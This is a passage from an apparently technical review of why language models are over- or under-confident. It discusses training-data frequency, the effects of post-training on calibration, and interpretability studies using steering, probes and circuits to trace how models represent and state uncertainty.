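All this requires δ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 60 per cent of the text but have 70 per cent of the model's probability. Scaling their probabilities down would lower the average penalty, and training should find such a simple improvement. A system can avoid errors altogether by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it is not calibrated in this sense because it does not reproduce the distribution of the text.

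The theorem is about errors, not the model's confidence in them. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday has an entropy of log 365 = 5.9 nats over the possible dates, so two sampled answers will almost always differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A model should therefore be visibly uncertain as well as wrong about rare facts, and where it is confidently wrong, something else must have contributed.

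### Confidence in common and rare facts

Most measurements show that models are less sure about rare things. In early comparisons, though, questions about obscure people or places may also have been harder in other ways. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, reduced this problem by asking the same multiple-choice question about a common and a rare entity of the same kind, such as two universities. They generated 283,455 such pairs.

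All the tested models were less accurate and more uncertain about the rare entities. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 69.0 per cent, and an uncertainty score based on perplexity rose from 77.6 to 117.4. Rare names are hard to predict as text, which could raise perplexity regardless of what the model has learned about the entities. But GPT-4o's stated uncertainty also more than doubled, from 14.2 to 31.0.

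Newer models have learned many facts that older ones did not know. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its questions from web pages that a quality filter had rejected. Its 1,094 questions cover 22 fields, and each is about a fact on which sources disagree. Some sources, for example, give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions, only one account for 45.3 per cent, and failed on the rest.

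The researchers also counted the documents that supported each account. When the count for the more common account was one standard deviation higher, the failure rate was 10.2 percentage points lower. When the count for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete answers was 15.1 points higher. That share also varied by field, from 38.7 per cent for people, organisations and events to 6.2 per cent for consumer products. Pan and colleagues suggest that this variation may partly reflect how often developers repeat Wikipedia in their training data.

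The benchmark measures recall, and its only evidence on uncertainty is a check on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, which recalled less when the reference answers had higher perplexity. But the results suggest that uneven exposure could produce false certainty. A model that has retained only the more common account may appear sure about something the sources disagree on.

### Counting what a model has seen

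These studies estimate exposure indirectly because most developers do not publish their training data. Zong and colleagues counted an entity's relations in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public web collection. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies entity counts from Dolma, the training corpus of the open OLMo models, to Llama and Qwen models as well, although nobody outside the companies that developed those two model families knows how much their training data overlap with Dolma.

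Even with a published corpus, it is hard to count exactly how often a fact appears. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever both of its entities occur in the same sentence. This misses facts spread over two sentences and includes sentences that mention both entities for some other reason. The method must also recognise "Boeing" as "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". Such errors make the measured relationship between frequency and recall less precise, but they are unlikely to have created it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in the pretraining of OLMo models, a fact's frequency in the known corpus strongly predicted the probability of correct recall.

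Token counts are a poorer guide to a model's confidence about facts. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model LLaDA had an average confidence of 0.68 for rare tokens in a fine-tuning dataset and 0.88 for the most common ones. The common tokens include words like "the", which are often easy to predict from grammar alone, so we can learn little about facts from this trend.

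*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found almost no benefit from having seen a text in training. It tested models trained on the Pile, a public corpus that includes abstracts of medical papers. The models classified sentences from abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Some sentences were in the Pile, and others came from abstracts published too late to be in it. For the base models, average entropy was high on both sets, at 1.32 to 1.35 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the sets.

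This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency. The models performed at about chance level, which leaves little room for exposure to make a difference. The researchers recorded only whether a sentence was in the corpus, not how often it appeared, and they cite earlier work suggesting that reliable recall takes more than 100 repetitions. Seeing a sentence also would not have given a model the answer, because the original abstracts do not label their sentences "conditional cause". The study does show that familiar text need not make a model more certain when the task requires more than recall.

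### Experiments that control frequency

Common facts could also be simpler or easier to guess, which would produce a correlation between frequency and confidence. To rule this out, researchers have to set the frequencies themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did so with bigram models, very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained thousands of these on facts about films, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theorem allows a rate well below 100 per cent because calibration also got worse as facts became rarer.

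They then fine-tuned small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, models trained on fewer facts that appeared only once generated fewer false statements. They also tried repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. T5-Small generated about 40 per cent fewer false statements and its calibration got worse, while its accuracy on direct prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" hardly changed. Repetition had concentrated the model's probability on the repeated examples, so it was less likely to generate the facts it had learned poorly. The GPT-2 models improved by only 8 to 10 per cent, and only when the repetition came early in training.

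These experiments show that frequency affects errors and calibration, at least in small models. But calibration here means that a model generates statements about as often as they occur in the true distribution, not that it is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.8. A more direct test of how frequency affects confidence would be to train a model on some invented facts once, others ten times and others a hundred times, then record its confidence in each.

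*The Future of Facts* (2026) trains models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, because the frequency of a real fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data. It then tests whether a model can produce each fact and whether the model can recognise the fact as correct. Adding a confidence score to both tests would show how confidence varies with a fact's frequency in training.

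### Why pretraining favours calibration

Kalai and colleagues rely on only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models may be calibrated in the stronger sense that matters to users. They measure a model's confidence by how often 50 sampled answers agree in meaning.

Their explanation extends the argument about easy improvements. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in its main answer to each of many questions, but only 60 per cent of those answers are right. Lowering the probability of every wording of the main answer would reduce the average penalty. To learn this correction, the model must be able to predict how often it would give each answer before it writes the first token. This is plausible when the question is about the capital of France, because the model can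 represent "probably Paris" before choosing a sentence, but less plausible for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps it has not yet written.

More than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models fit this account. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100 per cent of samples.

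The researchers also tested the mechanism itself by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions the add-on predicted well tended to be better calibrated. Part of the theory remains a conjecture, since the researchers have proved only weaker versions of two of its three steps.

If the account is right, a rare topic should lower a base model's confidence along with its accuracy, leaving calibration much the same. However, the result is for whole test sets, where calibration errors in different topics can cancel out.

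### What post-training changes

The penalty used in pretraining, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. If the model's first choice on some type of question is right 70 per cent of the time and its second choice 30 per cent, pretraining favours probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Now suppose the developers switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling in proportion to the old probabilities scores an average of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always giving the first choice scores an average of 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 1, although that answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Samples also agree more often, so their agreement overstates how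 likely the answer is to be right.

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. They compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on ranked pairs of answers, was much worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a similar result from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

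Imitating example answers can harm calibration, however. Dolly is a version of the Pythia base model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the medical sentences described above, Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Pythia had an accuracy of 25.1 per cent and an ECE of 0.13, while Dolly had an accuracy of 24.0 per cent and an ECE of 0.36. Fine-tuning reduced average entropy from 1.32 to 0.91 nats without improving accuracy. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, which may explain why this result differs from the Mistral one.

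Post-training can also make a model's answers more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers varied more across paraphrases of a question. Averaging over paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good for each wording.

### Rewards for guessing and for assurance

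The way developers measure progress may be part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They argue that optimising for these scores produces models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points for a target of 0.9. At that target, an answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average, and one with an 80 per cent chance loses 1 point. A model therefore scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

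This argument about incentives is not backed by an experiment that changes the grading and retrains a model. It also explains guessing better than it explains false confidence, because ordinary benchmarks would neither reward nor punish a model for adding that it is only 30 per cent sure of a guess.

Human ratings may discourage models from stating how confident they are. In their review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) discuss research on reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score answers during training. The reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with added assurance, and gave negative scores to statements that expressed doubt. The example answers used for fine-tuning may add to the bias against expressing doubt. In three of the four datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, phrases expressing certainty outnumbered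 those expressing doubt, although many were too ambiguous to classify.

The effect of training on numerical confidence is less clear. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that learning from human ratings made token probabilities less calibrated but stated percentages better calibrated. Anyone claiming that post-training harms calibration therefore needs to specify which confidence score they mean.

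### Training for calibrated confidence

If training can damage calibration, training with a different objective might restore it. One approach estimates the model's confidence separately, for example by measuring how often its sampled answers agree, and fine-tunes the model to state that estimate. Another uses reinforcement learning to reward the model when its stated confidence matches its correctness. A method called LACIE adds a second model that acts as a listener, and chooses which answers to reinforce based partly on whether they are right and whether the listener accepts them. Such methods were still uncommon when Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on stated confidence, 78 per cent of which relied on prompting alone.

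*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) presents a newer method that trains the distribution of a model's answers without using stated confidence, because a model may state different confidence scores in samples that give the same answer. Reinforcement learning already samples a group of answers to each question, so the method needs no extra sampling. Correct answers earn the usual reward plus a bonus for agreeing with the others in their group, while wrong answers earn a bonus for disagreeing with the others.

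The aim is for a model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones, which would make agreement among its answers a better guide to correctness. If a model always named Sydney as Australia's capital, the reward would push it to vary its answer, which would expose the mistake. But the reward favours agreement even when several answers are correct, so it could also teach a model to give the same animal every time it is asked to name one that lives in the desert. The reward also requires questions whose answers a program or another model can mark, and these are more common in mathematics than in fields where answers are usually essays.

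### Confidence as a style of writing

A model's stated confidence can also reflect how people write. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages and expressions of certainty in several kinds of text. "100 per cent" was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were certain. "50 per cent" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The frequency of words such as "probably" and "certainly" also varied between kinds of text.

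Six commercial models then answered 100 questions from each of several MMLU subject areas. The models expressed confidence in words, in numbers or not at all, depending on the subject, and their calibration also varied. Expressions that were frequent in the text collections also tended to be frequent in the answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. For percentages, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47.

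These correlations fit the idea that models copy habits of expression, but they do not prove it. Ulmer and colleagues did not know whether any of the models had been trained on the collections. The collections also represent genres, such as news and books, that each cover many subjects. The questions differed between subject areas, so the models' knowledge may have varied along with their style.

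Another of their experiments avoids this last problem by putting the same 250 trivia questions to the models in different imagined situations, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies they almost always expressed it, often in both. Calibration changed drastically between situations. The conventions of legal or medical writing might also change a model's stated confidence, but that remains to be tested with the questions held fixed.

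### Tracing stated confidence to documents

Because the OLMo models' training data is public, researchers can look in it for documents that influenced the confidence a model states. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had a model answer a question and give the probability that its answer was correct. They then retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply.

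To estimate each text's influence, they calculated how the parameters would change from training on that text and from training on the model's own response. The more similar the directions of the two changes, the higher the influence score. For every question, they compared each subject text with each confidence text and counted how often each kind scored higher.

| Model | Subject-text wins per confidence-text win | Share of comparisons won by subject texts |
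|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, texts about confidence mattered more often than texts about the subject. Xia and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned to imitate expressions of certainty without learning when they are justified. They also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to these surface patterns, but one larger model is not enough to establish a trend.

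The result also depends on how influence is summarized. For more than half of the questions, the most influential text for the 13-billion-parameter model was about confidence, but the average influence of the ten subject texts was higher than that of the ten confidence texts.

The method has other limits. The search relies on shared words, so it can miss a relevant document that uses different ones, and 20 texts are a tiny part of the corpus. A single text may also contain both subject matter and expressions of confidence. More worryingly, leaving the model's stated confidence out of the calculation hardly changed the results. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the ratio moved only from 0.78 to 0.75. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the score mainly reflects similarity to the question, the answer and the request, and has little connection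 to the stated confidence. Testing whether the confidence texts caused the stated confidence would require retraining the model without them and seeing whether it changed.

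## What happens inside the model when it is unsure?

A trained model uses the same parameters for every question, but its hidden states change from one question to the next. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. If a model represents its own uncertainty before it writes an answer, that representation would be in the hidden states.

A probe can show that hidden states differ between questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong. To find out whether the model uses this difference, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see how the output changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

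A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a single one of them seldom has a clear meaning. Meanings more often correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

hidden state ≈ activation₁ × direction₁ + activation₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

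For any token, most feature activations are zero, so researchers can collect the texts on which a feature is active and work out what it seems to represent. They can also add a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs, which they call steering.

### Features that track familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features were in the middle layers and separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and on *12 Angry Men*. Another was active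 on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on *20 Angry Men*, a film that does not exist.

The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and it could make the model decline even a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. In one case, the model invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

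The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a recognition mechanism the base model already had. They also found a possible link between this mechanism and recall. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, collect facts about a name in the later layers. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too.

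A separate search compared right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined. In the older Gemma 2B, the activity of one feature just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### Does the model use these features?

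The steering added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and such a large change could affect the output through routes that the model does not normally use. In October, Che and Li (2026) re-examined the two name features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, which separates four possible claims about a feature, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test | Result for the unknown-name feature |
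|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature separates known from unknown names | Measure it on new names | AUROC of 0.745 |
| Control | Pushing the feature changes behaviour | Steer the model | Abstention rises from 33% to 79% |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour | Copy the value from an unknown-name question into a known-name question | 12% of the natural difference |
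| Use | The model relies on the feature | Copy the value in the opposite direction | 7% of the natural difference |

The first two results confirm the earlier findings. The known-name feature separated the names even better, with an AUROC of 0.874. But neither result shows that the feature matters when nobody is steering the model.

To test that, Che and Li set the unknown-name feature to the 95th percentile of its natural values at the last token of the name. Abstention on 400 new questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature to the value reached by steering raised abstention by 12.0 points. That is a fairer comparison than the 46-point rise from steering, which also changed every later token in the prompt.

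The last two tests in the table used 148 questions about unknown names, matched with questions of the same type about known names. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the known-name questions reproduced 12 per cent of this difference, or about 3 points, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5 per cent. Copying in the opposite direction removed 7 per cent of the difference for the unknown-name feature and 20 per cent for the known-name feature. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, so each feature may contribute a little or nothing.

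The known-name feature also failed a test of whether it helps the model recall facts. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helps the model recall the fact is evidently in the hidden state but not in this feature.

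These tests can detect an effect when there is one. Che and Li applied a similar edit to a direction that governs whether a model refuses an instruction. Setting that direction to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

### Broader directions in Llama and Gemma

The autoencoder may have split recognition of names across many features, so Che and Li tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. They also added rescue, a second test of whether the model uses a direction. Rescue disturbs the model at an earlier layer to change its behaviour, restores the direction's natural value at a later layer, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

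| Representation | Copied in (sufficiency) | Removed (use) | Rescued (use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Name direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Grammar features, Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% | 88% |

The last row covers a set of 147 features that track whether a subject is singular or plural, and so whether "is" or "are" should follow. Its results are close to what would be expected if the model produces a behaviour mainly through the representation being tested.

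The two name directions gave opposite results. In Llama, copying in the value for an unknown name produced almost the usual rate of abstention, but removing it made little difference. In Gemma, removing the value eliminated most of the effect, but copying it in produced only about a quarter of it. Llama may have several routes to abstention, so that one is enough to trigger it and the others still work when that one is removed. Gemma may need several signals together, so that removing one prevents most abstention but adding one has a limited effect. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network could be compensating for the removed direction in Llama.

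The edits that copied in or removed the name directions changed only one token at one layer. The extent of an edit matters, because removing the refusal direction in one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from the whole network and found a large drop in abstention. Because their edit was more extensive, their result and the 7 per cent in the first table can both be right.

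### Declining and hedging

Steering can also make a model begin a refusal without finishing it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, took questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly and pushed its hidden state in the direction associated with refusals. Most responses then began like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the others went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal produced the same share of full refusals, so the push seems to have done little more than change the first words.

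Kazei found three directions that had this effect, at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another, so there is no single "refusal direction". Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. This suggests that the directions affect whether the model attempts an answer but have little effect on the facts it can recall.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) examines uncertainty that comes from the question instead of from missing knowledge. In one of its stories, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. A model asked whether the pencil is in the blue box should say that it might be. Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of such cases when it completed a sentence, in 27 per cent when it could say "I don't know", and in 80 per cent when it rated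 its confidence from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the features that pushed the next word towards "is" or "might". A broad set of features, active in both kinds of story, produced the certain answers, while the uncertain answers depended on a small set of dedicated features. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99 per cent to zero, but suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on certain answers. This model seems to answer with certainty by default and to express uncertainty only when the uncertainty features are active enough.

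Strengthening the same 20 features corrected many of the overconfident errors, but hardly any of the numerical ones.

| How the model expressed uncertainty | Overconfident errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The researchers applied this change only to answers they already knew were wrong. A working system would have to apply it to every question, and might then hedge on answers it should state plainly. The numerical ratings barely moved because the model had put an average probability of 0.95 on the rating 5, so a numerical rating apparently depends on something else.

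### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model could work out a rating then by going back over the question and answer, or it could retrieve an assessment it formed while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two accounts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompts contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request, ending in a colon, for a confidence rating. The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request, because a token can draw information only from earlier tokens.

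Steering at the line break still raised or lowered the stated confidence, but steering at the next token had no effect. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon. This order fits the idea that the model stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers replaced the hidden states of the answer with averages from other trials, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original state only at the line break brought back some of that confidence. In the other, they moved the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer reduced the confidence stated for a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the confidence stated for a low-confidence answer. Swaps between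 answers with similar confidence had less effect, so the line break carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked certain tokens from drawing on others in 500 trials with a short prompt. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed the rating in about 10 per cent of trials, no more than in a control condition. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21 per cent. In a longer prompt, blocking this second link had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the many tokens in between. The evidence that the model stores an assessment early is strong, but the line break is probably only one of the places where it does so.

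Che and Li's objection to strong steering applies less here because the altered hidden states stayed within the range of variation between ordinary trials, and the swaps used values the model itself had produced. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on mathematics and MMLU questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about confidence was spread across the reasoning trace, and disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect.

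The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10.0 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38.0 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues describe the assessment as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Despite the extra information, stated confidence was a worse guide to errors than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

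### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Language models often rate their wrong answers highly, which is puzzling if they assess their answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit that could be responsible, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one and asked it to rate its confidence again. They kept the cases in which this greatly reduced the model's confidence, and compared the two runs to see which components had pushed the original rating up.

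The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found has 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 per cent of the total. By itself it reproduced at least 70 per cent of the difference in confidence, and removing it eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the preference for high ratings. Most of the effective components lay in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same for two sets of factual questions and for MMLU. This overlap suggests that the tendency towards high ratings is general, although they compared sets of questions and not individual subjects.

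To test whether the circuit detects if an answer is true, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In one wrong answer, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. The table shows the average change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, in logits.

| Substitute answer | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Politician | −8.50 |
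| Right, in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Wrong but plausible | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the substitute answer was right, wrong or absurd. The high rating seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. This fits the finding that models assess their answers, if they do so by checking for agreement with their first choice. A model that has learned something false would then rate the false answer highly and the true one poorly.

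Zhao and colleagues also altered the output of the ten most important components while the models rated their answers, either by replacing it with an average or by subtracting part of the direction linked to overconfidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before the intervention and with the best setting.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.018 |
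| NQOpen (questions from Google searches) | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

These improvements are large but somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best setting using the same questions they used to measure the improvements. Lowering every rating to the model's overall accuracy would also reduce the ECE, without helping a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and converts its ratings with a fitted curve, did about as well, with an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. The intervention is mainly useful as evidence that these components cause part of the overconfidence.

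Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, made a similar attempt with a different confidence score, the probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice tests. They switched off typically six to eight attention heads in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the heads switched off, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.037 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, compared with 0.056 after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by a fitted number. But the heads linked to confident errors must also do something useful, because when Ren and colleagues switched off all of those heads and no others, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to about 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

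### How easily an answer changes

Another approach measures how hard one has to push a model's hidden states to change its answer, rather than relying on the confidence the model states. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) first used the Jacobian lens to estimate which word the hidden states were leading towards. They then pushed the hidden states in the last ten layers towards or away from that word, in growing steps, until the meaning of the answer changed. The robustness margin is the size of the smallest push that changed the meaning, as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

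Right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of three models and five question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the averages were 0.151 and 0.047. The margin detected errors with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. Detection was weakest on some of the medical questions and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA had an average margin of 0.137, close to the 0.151 for its right answers on TriviaQA, so an answer based on a misconception can be nearly as stable inside a model as a correct one.

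Komanduri and colleagues also trained models on texts about particular entities. When an answer changed from wrong to right, its margin grew, which suggests that learning a fact makes the answer more stable as well as more likely.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the question?

The margin is calculated without labels of right and wrong, whereas a probe learns from such labels and can pick up shortcuts. One shortcut is to recognise the subject of the question, which inflates AUROC when subjects are pooled. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 science questions correctly but only 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the subject will have an AUROC of 0.85 overall, but 0.50 within each subject. The high overall score would look like evidence that the model represents which questions it can answer correctly.

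Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe this problem and two others like it. The form of a question can reveal the likely result, because even a guess is right half the time when there are two options. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the probe can learn that answers to questions of this type tend to be marked wrong. The subject shortcut is common in practice. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others.

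Seo and colleagues propose to estimate the effect of all such shortcuts together and subtract it:

self-knowledge ≈ score of the full probe − score from information about the question alone

One paper concludes that existing methods of predicting errors rely heavily on information about the question, and that such predictors transfer poorly to new data. However, subtracting the question's contribution can remove too much. If a model has learned little history, a probe that detects the missing facts and a probe that recognises history questions will make many of the same predictions, and this method attributes all of the overlap to the question.

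Kazei applied the same logic and measured how much probes outperformed classifiers that see only the question. These classifiers used the question's words, its length, any year it mentioned and, in the most demanding versions, labels for its domain and difficulty. The probes read the hidden state just before the first token of the answer and predicted either whether the model would decline or answer wrongly, or whether it would answer correctly.

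| Model | Prediction | Question set | Gain over the best question-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decline or answer wrongly | ConfabQA | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | Decline or answer wrongly | ConfabQA | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Decline or answer wrongly | ConfabQA | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer correctly | ConfabQA | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Answer correctly | PopQA and TriviaQA | 21 to 25 points |

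In Qwen and Gemma, the hidden state contains information about whether the model is about to decline to answer. Qwen's hidden state added almost no information about whether an answer would be right, although a probe could look successful when compared only with always guessing the most common outcome. ConfabQA is Kazei's own set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Gains of 2 or 3 points are within the noise.

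Llama is the exception, and it kept most of its advantage when Kazei trained the probe on one question set and tested it on another. A larger Qwen model showed no similar gain, so size alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. Such training could make a model represent its own errors more clearly, but nobody has yet trained the same model with and without this step to find out.

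Probes that read the hidden state after an answer face a similar objection, because the answer's wording may reveal the error. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that wrote conclusions from given premises. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to spot. Four features of the question, including its length and number of premises, also predicted correctness better than every probe applied before the answer, when tested on new kinds of problem. The hidden states may still contain self-knowledge, but the probes' success is not evidence of it. To account for cues in the text, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own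 Errors* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses the words and lengths of the question and the answer.

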